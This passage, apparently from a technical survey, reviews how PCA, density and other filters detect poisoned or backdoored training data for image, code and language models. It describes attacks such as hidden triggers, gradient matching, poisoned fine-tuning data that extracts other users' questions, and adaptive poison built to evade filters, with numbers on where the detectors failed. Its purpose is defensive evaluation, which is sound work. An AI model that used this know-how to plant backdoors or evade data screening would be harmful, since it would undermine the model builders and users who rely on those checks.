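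*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack that leaves the patch out of the training data. The attacker takes a picture from the target class and changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, until the picture's feature vector resembles that of a picture from another class with the patch on it. The patch appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor.

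In Saha and colleagues' main experiment, the victim downloads a network trained on ImageNet and trains only its last layer to distinguish two classes. With 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones in the target class, accuracy fell to 43.7% on images with the patch but was 98.2% on ordinary images. The researchers then applied spectral signatures to the target class and removed the 135 images with the highest scores. They repeated this for ten pairs of classes.

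| Pairs of classes | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0 | 135 |
| 1 of 10 | 55 | 80 |
| 1 of 10 | 8 | 127 |

Removing 135 images at random would catch 15 poisoned ones on average, so in most pairs the detector did worse than chance. The poisoned images must have had unusually small projections onto the leading direction. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images of the target class. Another likely reason is that the victim never retrained the layers that computed the features, so training could not amplify anything the poisoned images had in common.

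Gradient matching is a clean-label attack that needs no trigger. The attacker picks one image for the network to misclassify, then makes small changes to training images of the desired class so that each training step on them moves the network's weights in roughly the direction that would cause this misclassification. Unlike feature collision, it does not require the poisoned images to have features similar to those of the chosen image.

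In a test on CIFAR-10, 2,000 training images (4%) were poisoned, all in one class of 5,000. An outlier filter that removed 500 images from this class caught 248 poisoned ones, compared with 200 for a random choice. When it removed 1,000, it caught 467, compared with 400. The filter was not described as PCA or KDE, so the result does not measure either method directly. But the poisoned and clean images had about the same distribution of distances from the class mean, which makes them hard to separate with any detector based on distance.

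Some backdoors with a trigger also leave no visible signature. *WaNet* (2021) introduced a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. For 5,000 clean and 1,172 backdoored CIFAR-10 images, projections onto the leading direction did not separate the two groups. *WaNet* proposes that this is because the warp, unlike ordinary triggers, does not depend on a few dominant neurons.

The hidden-trigger, gradient-matching and warping attacks were not designed to evade the detectors that failed to find them. All three tests predate SPECTRE, whose robust whitening might have found some of this poison, but whitening can only amplify a difference that exists in the features.

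### Kernel density on backdoored inputs

KDE is used much less in this literature. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adapts the density score of Feinman and colleagues to backdoors, using normal samples of the predicted class as the reference set. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. The adversarial examples come from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

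| Data and trigger | Backdoored inputs | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, white square | 99.99 | 85.49 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 99.25 | 79.52 |
| Faces, square | 99.64 | 80.75 |
| Faces, pattern across the whole picture | 70.85 | 77.95 |

The detector worked almost perfectly on the three square triggers but much less well on the pattern that covers the whole picture. Jin and colleagues argue that backdoored inputs are easier to find than adversarial examples because they lie further from the boundary between classes. An adversarial example only has to be changed enough to cross the boundary, while a trigger has to work on every picture.

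This experiment tested inputs to a trained model, not training data. Jin and colleagues also assumed that plenty of clean samples were available and chose the bandwidth for each data set by experiment. In a contaminated training set, the density score could make poisoned samples look normal. To plant the backdoor in the digits, they added the trigger to 6,000 training images, about as many as an average digit class contains, and labelled them all "1". If the reference set were every image labelled "1", the poisoned images would have thousands of close neighbours and therefore a high density.

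Using KDE to find backdoors therefore requires either a trusted reference set or a search for dense groups as well as sparse samples. Jin and colleagues' experiments support using a trusted set, at least for triggers of this kind, but provide no evidence about density estimates fitted to the suspect data.

### Code models

Code from public repositories is a natural target for poisoning, since anyone can contribute to it. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied models that write a short description of a piece of code. They used three kinds of trigger, none of which changes what the code does:

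- a fixed piece of dead code, meaning code that never runs;
- dead code generated at random from a grammar, so that it varies between samples;
- an adaptive trigger, which depends on the code into which the attacker inserts it.

Without a defence, all three attacks succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. Reading the samples may not help much. Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which people identified only 4.45% of the poisoned code.

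Earlier work on code had mostly copied its settings for spectral signatures from image research or from one early study of code models. Le and colleagues varied three of these settings: the number of leading directions (from 1 to 50), the model that computes the features (CodeBERT or CodeT5) and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). This gave 28 configurations for each of nine attacks. In two thirds of the attacks, the best configuration differed from the usual one and lowered attack success by a further 41.67 percentage points on average. For the grammar-based trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, attack success after retraining was 100% with the usual settings and 4.29% with the best ones.

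PCA can thus work well on code, but the best settings are hard to find. No configuration was best for every attack, although those that worked well at low poisoning rates had features in common, as did those that worked well at high rates. Measuring attack success requires inputs that contain the trigger, which a real screener does not have. The 4.29% is therefore what is possible with the right settings, and someone screening for unknown poison could not expect to match it.

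Choosing the settings that remove the most known poison is not a reliable way to reduce attack success. Le and colleagues found only a weak correlation between recall (the share of poison removed) and attack success after retraining. They propose another measure that tracks attack success more closely and takes much less computation. Removing 10% of the data is also wasteful, because if 1% is poisoned, at least nine tenths of the deleted samples are clean.

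### Fine-tuning data for language models

Some poison for language models looks like ordinary training data and has no odd trigger phrase. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) consider a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from many contributors, one of whom is an attacker trying to extract the others' questions. Each poisoned sample pairs a request for a question on some topic, such as matrices, with a question on that topic. After training, the model is more likely to reproduce other contributors' questions when the attacker asks it for a question.

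The attack needs few poisoned samples. With 50, one model reproduced 8.84% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38% without poisoning.

Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned samples with 5,040 ordinary ones. They ran three text anomaly detectors on the instructions, the responses and both together, setting each detector to flag 2% of the data. They also asked a language model to judge the quality of each sample. The table shows the best result for each method.

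| Method | Text used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| DATE | Instructions | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| SIK | Responses | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Language model as judge | Both | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |

In five of the nine tests, the anomaly detectors flagged no poisoned samples. CVDD, which learns a description of normal text, did best by a wide margin. It probably benefited from the poisoned responses being questions instead of the expected answers. When CVDD used both parts of each sample, its F1 fell to 0.139.

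Even the best detector missed 61% of the poisoned samples, which makes it inadequate as an automatic filter. The result is more encouraging for a human reviewer, because more than a third of the samples that CVDD flagged were poisoned, compared with about 2% of the whole dataset, though the reviewer would still have to recognise a reasonable mathematics question as part of an attack.

The low scores show that methods designed for text can miss poison made of fluent, relevant samples. None of the four methods is PCA or KDE, so the scores do not measure how well either would perform here. Spectral signatures would also need some adaptation, because free-form questions and answers have no class labels to group them by.

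### Which network should compute the features

The detectors in these experiments differ in the network that supplied their features as well as in their use of PCA and KDE.

| Detector or test | PCA or KDE? | Source of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 | PCA | Network trained on the suspect data |
| Activation clustering | Neither (ICA and k-means) | Network trained on the suspect data |
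| SPECTRE | PCA, with robust whitening | Network trained on the suspect data |
| Spectral signatures on hidden triggers | PCA | Earlier network, with only its last layer retrained |
| Density of backdoored inputs | KDE | Backdoored network, with clean reference samples |
| CVDD, DATE and SIK | Neither | Text representations separate from the fine-tuned model |

Features from an independent network seemed safer for finding mislabelled samples, but there is a reason to look for backdoors with a network trained on the suspect data. Nothing in an independent network's training would lead it to amplify a trigger it has never seen, and it may treat a coloured pixel as noise. The successes of spectral signatures and SPECTRE all depend on a network that has learned the backdoor. An early checkpoint may help with wrong labels, but it could come before the network has learned the backdoor.

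An independent network can still help find some backdoor samples because their labels are wrong. It should place a truck with a patch among the other trucks, even if the truck is labelled "deer". Comparing the sample's density among trucks and among deer would then reveal the wrong label, whether or not the network detects the patch. This would not work for a clean-label poison, such as a picture of a deer with slightly altered pixels. The independent network would probably place that picture among the other deer, because the attacker optimised the pixels for a different network.

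Computing both sets of features is therefore worthwhile when resources allow. Spectral scores or SPECTRE can use the network trained on the suspect data, while density comparisons between classes can use the independent network. A sample is worth inspecting if its features resemble those of trucks in the independent network but those of deer in the network trained on the suspect data, although an honest labelling error can produce the same pattern. An attack is more likely if many such samples have something in common, such as a patch in the same corner.

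To choose the layer and the number of directions, a screener can plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the data, train a network on it and see which settings find the known poison. This takes a few extra training runs for a small image network. For a large language model, even one extra run may be too expensive, and a smaller model trained on the same data may not learn the same backdoor. The test also works only for poison that resembles the planted kind. For example, spectral signatures removed the backdoor planted with 500 coloured-pixel images but not the one planted with 500 faint-wave images.

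## What a poisoner who knows the detector can still do

Most of the attackers in the previous experiments ignored the detector. An adaptive poisoner can choose to submit only samples that the detector will accept, so the defender's protection depends on how much harm those samples can do.

### The region that a filter accepts

If a defender removes every sample with a high reconstruction error or a low density, the remaining samples lie near the principal subspace, in places where the reference data are dense enough. In the six-point example, suppose the three points on the right are cats and the three on the left are dogs. The defender sets the thresholds for each class at its highest error and lowest leave-one-out density. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the filter accepts any "cat" between positions 1.1 and 4.9 and within 0.2 of the x-axis. The region for dogs is the mirror image.

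A classifier doesn't need to move its boundary away from 0 to fit poison in these regions, because every accepted cat is to the right of 0 and every accepted dog is to the left. Looser thresholds might accept "cats" as far left as -1 and "dogs" as far right as 1. An attacker could exploit this overlap, because no boundary would classify every acceptable sample correctly.

The filter needs both thresholds. If it used only the reconstruction error, it would accept a sample labelled "cat" at (-12, 0), far beyond the dogs, so it would not limit the harm one sample can do.

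### A certified limit on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage accepted samples can do. In their model, the attacker knows the clean data and the defender's method, and adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned samples to $n$ clean ones. The defender discards everything outside a region $F$ and trains on the rest. The average loss on new data is then at most about

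$$\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L(\theta; D_c)$ is its total loss on the clean data, and $\ell$ is its loss on one sample. The bound is the smallest value, over all possible models, of the average clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest loss that any accepted sample could cause. Training finds the model with the lowest loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so the trained model's loss on that data is no higher than that of the model that gives the bound. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed the bound either.

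Steinhardt and colleagues used the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, where the label $y$ is 1 or -1 and $f(x)$ is the model's output. This loss is at least 1 for every misclassified sample, so a bound on the average loss also bounds the error rate. For the positions in the six-point example, the tight filter gives a bound of zero for any amount of poison. With the loose filter, the bound is 0.045 for 3% poison and 0.45 for 30%.

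The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The model's average loss is about the same on new data as on the clean training data.
- The filter removes few clean samples that matter to the model.
- The loss is convex, so training reliably finds the best model. This excludes training a whole neural network, but allows training a linear classifier on fixed features.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested filters that remove samples too far from their class mean, both overall and along the line between the two class means. The table gives the test error in per cent under the strongest attack they found. "Dogs and fish" contains photographs represented by neural network features, and IMDB contains film reviews represented by their words.

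| Data | Class means used by the filter | Poison added | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | True | 30 | 1 | At most 4 |
| Dogs and fish | True | 30 | 1 | At most 4 |
| IMDB | True | 3 | 12 | 23 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | Estimated from poisoned data | 30 | 1 | 40 |
| Dogs and fish | Estimated from poisoned data | 30 | 1 | 22 |

With the true means, the certified limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. The reviews were much easier to attack because many of their 89,527 features are irrelevant to the label, and these enlarge the accepted region without moving the classes apart.

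The last two rows show the danger of fitting a filter to data that may be poisoned. Enough poison shifts the estimated means, and the accepted region moves with them. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image sets with up to 5% poison.

They did not test PCA or KDE, but the same calculation could cover a PCA filter that also limits $T^2$, because it is easy to find the largest loss a linear classifier can have on a point the filter accepts. The region a KDE filter accepts can consist of several separate pieces, which makes the largest loss harder to find.

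The bound concerns average loss on ordinary inputs, so it does not rule out a backdoor, which affects only inputs with the trigger.

### What adaptive attacks have achieved

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks that defeated filters based on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular values. With 3% poisoned data, they raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 29%. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports that Qi and colleagues (2023) defeated defences that assume poisoned and clean samples have separable features.

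Both results matter for PCA because the singular-value filter uses PCA's reconstruction error without subtracting the mean, and spectral signatures and SPECTRE both need separable features. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated a KDE detector for altered images on CIFAR-10.

### When the attacker poisons the detector

People who monitor computer networks and factories faced this problem before people who train large models did. Network and factory detectors learn what is normal from recent data, which an attacker may be able to influence.

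In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a PCA detector for unusual traffic in large networks. Moderate amounts of poisoned traffic greatly improved an attacker's chance of escaping detection later, and keeping more principal components did not help. Rubinstein and colleagues then built a detector from a robust form of PCA. Poisoning had little effect on this detector, which kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

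*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) derived limits for a simpler detector, which flags any point further than a radius $r$ from the mean of the data. The analysis is also relevant to KDE, because KDE ranks points by distance from the mean in the mapped space.

Suppose the detector updates its mean after every accepted point and always gives the new point a weight of $1/n$. One point can then shift the mean by at most $r/n$, so a shift of $D$ radii takes at least $nD$ points. If the detector instead weights all past and new points equally, each new point can shift the mean less than the one before, and the minimum rises to about $n(e^D-1)$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 5$, the attacker needs at least 5,000 points in the first case and about 147,000 in the second. However, equal weighting also makes the detector adapt poorly to legitimate changes.

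Limiting the attacker's share of the data gives stronger protection. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the new points, the legitimate points keep pulling the mean back. On average, the two effects balance at a shift of no more than

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii. With 5% of the data, the attacker can shift the mean by only about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. With 50%, the limit is one radius. This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting all the legitimate points. In practice, a large shift would cause false alarms on legitimate data, and Kloft and Laskov show that a cap on the false alarm rate also limits the attacker. Their experiments on real web traffic confirmed the bounds.

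### Two studies of industrial sensors

Autoencoders also score samples by reconstruction error. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether an attacker could poison an autoencoder that monitors a small water treatment plant. The attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, which retrained only on data that had raised no alarm. The attacker wanted the detector to accept a later false reading, such as a low water level in a full tank, without causing false alarms on normal data.

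Poisoning failed for six of the ten planned sensor attacks. It worked for the other four only after Kravchik and Shabtai made the false readings less extreme. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of those four attacks, and a lower alarm threshold stopped the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that poisoning was difficult because physical laws tie the sensors together and because the autoencoder had too few parameters to learn the false readings without changing its predictions for normal data.

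A second study, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020), weakened this conclusion later that year. It simulated seven of the ten attacks on recordings of normal operation. Poisoning succeeded for all seven when the autoencoder's input sequences were very short, and for six when they were longer. Two of the successful attacks used the same four signals with which they had failed in the first study. The results may differ because the simulated readings were less extreme. In the first study, most of the attacks set a sensor's reading far above its highest value in training.

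Even so, the second study found several ways to make poisoning harder:

- **Longer sequences.** The attacker needed between 1 and 11 poisoned samples for the shortest sequences, but between 5 and 39 for the longest. The detector's F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.846 for single readings to 0.828.
- **A lower threshold.** Many attacks failed when the threshold was 0.1 instead of 0.2. On this data, it could go as low as 0.05 without false alarms.
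- **Two detectors.** In a test on artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to fool one detector and 5 to fool another, but 62 to fool both at once.

### Which constraints carry over to training sets

These attackers had to get one particular anomaly past a detector. This was harder because legitimate data kept arriving, false alarms could alert the operator, and in the water plant a false reading had to agree with sensors the attacker did not control.

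Few of these obstacles protect a training set collected from the internet. A poisoner can often choose every pixel or word of a sample, so there may be no independent measurement to check it against. No one sees a false alarm while the data set is growing. If the filter runs only once, there is no earlier subspace to compare with the current one.

The attacker's share of the data is usually small, which helps keep the detector's mean and subspace in place. But this doesn't limit what the poison can do to the model, because a backdoor doesn't have to move either of them. Souly and colleagues planted one with only 250 documents.

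### Can a backdoor look like a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature. They give three examples:

- They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". A network trained on these pictures then tended to classify other things with hats as cats.
- Networks trained on the unmodified ImageNet data tend to classify a picture as a tennis ball if someone adds a tennis ball to it.
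- On CIFAR-10, adding antlers to other animals makes networks more likely to classify them as deer.

The hats are a deliberate backdoor and the tennis balls and antlers occur naturally, but all three can control the network's prediction in the same way. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives evidence that networks trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most planted backdoors.

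Every defence therefore needs an assumption that separates poison from ordinary data. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption they make.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples have separable features | An adaptive attacker makes their features similar |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The trigger has another form but is still hard to notice |
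| Poisoned samples do not help the model classify clean data | The poisoned samples have correct labels and do help |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Good accuracy also depends on rare features |

PCA and KDE filters usually rely on the assumption in the first row.

The argument rules out a detector that works for every data set and every trigger, but not one that works when its assumption holds or one that uses information from outside the data set. For example, if all the cats with hats came from one new account, that would be reason to investigate, even if the pictures looked natural. The argument is also more about what the attacker intended than about the damage. Someone who trains a network may want to know that hats make it predict "cat", whether or not anybody planned it.

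Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more sample with that feature to the training set changes the model's output on such samples. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better backdoor, and a detector would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

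To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each of eight backdoor experiments. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the images, or 20% in one experiment, and retrained. With the new method, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 83.1% and 85.1% in all eight experiments, compared with 13.3% to 85.6% with spectral signatures. With SPECTRE, which they ran in six of the experiments, it was between 20.2% and 80.7%, much worse than Hayase and colleagues had reported. The new method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

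The assumption did not always hold. In one experiment with 5% poison, training on half of the data fully planted the backdoor, so an extra poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was almost zero. Training on 30% instead fixed this. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, which an ordinary defender would not know.

### What filters still achieve

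All the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested failed against the filters, because they had not been designed to evade them. A filter may therefore still stop someone who copies a published attack without adapting it.

A filter may also force an adaptive attacker to use weaker poison. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a filter in *TraceGuard*. They reason that a small group of poisoned samples must repeatedly push the model in the same direction, and that this repetition should leave traces in the data. An attacker who removed the traces would also weaken the attack.

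TraceGuard screens pairs of images and texts, and it uses neither PCA nor KDE. It computes six measures from the feature vectors of networks that were not trained on the suspect data. Some compare a sample's neighbours among the images with its neighbours among the texts. Others detect phrases that recur across samples, or test whether deleting a phrase makes a text match the texts of similar images better. TraceGuard then removes samples that rank near the top on several measures, and it sets the number to remove without being given the poison rate.

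Li, Xiao and colleagues tested the method on 19 attacks. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. VDC, the rival with the highest recall, removed 46.9% of the poisoned samples and 23.0% of the clean ones. After the model was retrained on the filtered data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases.

Finding most of the poison did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard found 91.3% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet the attack's success rate after retraining was 94.0%, slightly higher than without the filter. In a separate test, removing all the poison lowered the success rate to 1.55%, so the few samples the filter missed were enough to keep the attack working.

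The TraceGuard tests also included an attacker who had full knowledge of the method and adapted the poison to evade it. In one test, against an attack called BadCLIP++, recall fell to 1%, but the adapted attack succeeded only 8.1% of the time even without a filter, compared with 87.4% for the original. TraceGuard is meant to force this trade-off between evading the filter and attacking successfully, but a second adapted attack avoided much of it. Recall fell to 12.7%, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.5%.

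TraceGuard also missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four tested poison rates below 5%. On unpoisoned data, it removed 5% to 10% of the samples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from several, so a large number of removals is not evidence of an attack.

### How to evaluate a filter

Kloft and Laskov recommend starting with a precise description of the attacker. For a training set, the description should cover how many samples the attacker can add, whether the attacker controls their labels, and what the attacker knows. The next steps are to find the best attack within those limits and to measure or bound its effect. The safest assumption is that the attacker knows the method, because people can often find out or guess how a filter works.

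Testing the filter against published attacks is a reasonable minimum, but if those attacks weren't designed to evade it, passing is little evidence that it would stop an attacker who adapts to it. A separate team should therefore try to defeat the filter on an isolated copy of the data. Even if the team fails, someone else may succeed. Where the assumptions of Steinhardt and colleagues hold, a certified bound is stronger evidence because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

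The ToxicTextCLIP result shows why the evaluation should include retraining the model and measuring whether the attack still works. It should also compare the filter with random removal of the same number of samples. For BadCLIP++, random removal left the attack's success rate above 87%, while TraceGuard reduced it to 4.2%, so a smaller training set was not enough to stop the attack.

The tests should include several poison rates, especially low ones, and unpoisoned data. The defender should fix the thresholds before looking at the results, because otherwise the filter may work only against the attacks used to tune it.

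### What to combine with a filter

A trusted reference set prevents poison from moving the accepted region, but it can't stop poison that lies inside the region. A real reference set would probably work less well than the true class means that Steinhardt and colleagues used.

A defender who records where each sample came from can limit how much any one source contributes. If no account may supply more than ten documents, an attacker who needs 250 must control at least 25 accounts. That does little to stop an attacker if accounts are free, so the limit should apply to something harder to obtain, such as a verified identity or an established website. The records also let the defender remove everything from a source after finding poison in a few of its samples.

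Another approach, gradient shaping, limits how much each sample can change the model during training, for example with the methods used for privacy protection. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal "brittle" because it depends on the suspect data or on a model trained on them. Samples with similar features can also affect training very differently, which a filter based only on features would miss. However, gradient shaping also makes it harder for the model to learn from rare legitimate samples, such as 1s with serifs.

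Some defences train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. A poisoned sample can then affect only the models trained on its part, so a small number of poisoned samples provably cannot change the result. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that keeping the models accurate limits how many poisoned samples these guarantees can cover.

Two filters can also be better than one if they fail in different ways, as in the test with two autoencoders. PCA and KDE scores computed from the same features may fail together, because an attacker who makes those features look normal can evade both. A check on the source of the samples, or on features from an unrelated network, is more likely to catch the poisoned samples that both scores miss.
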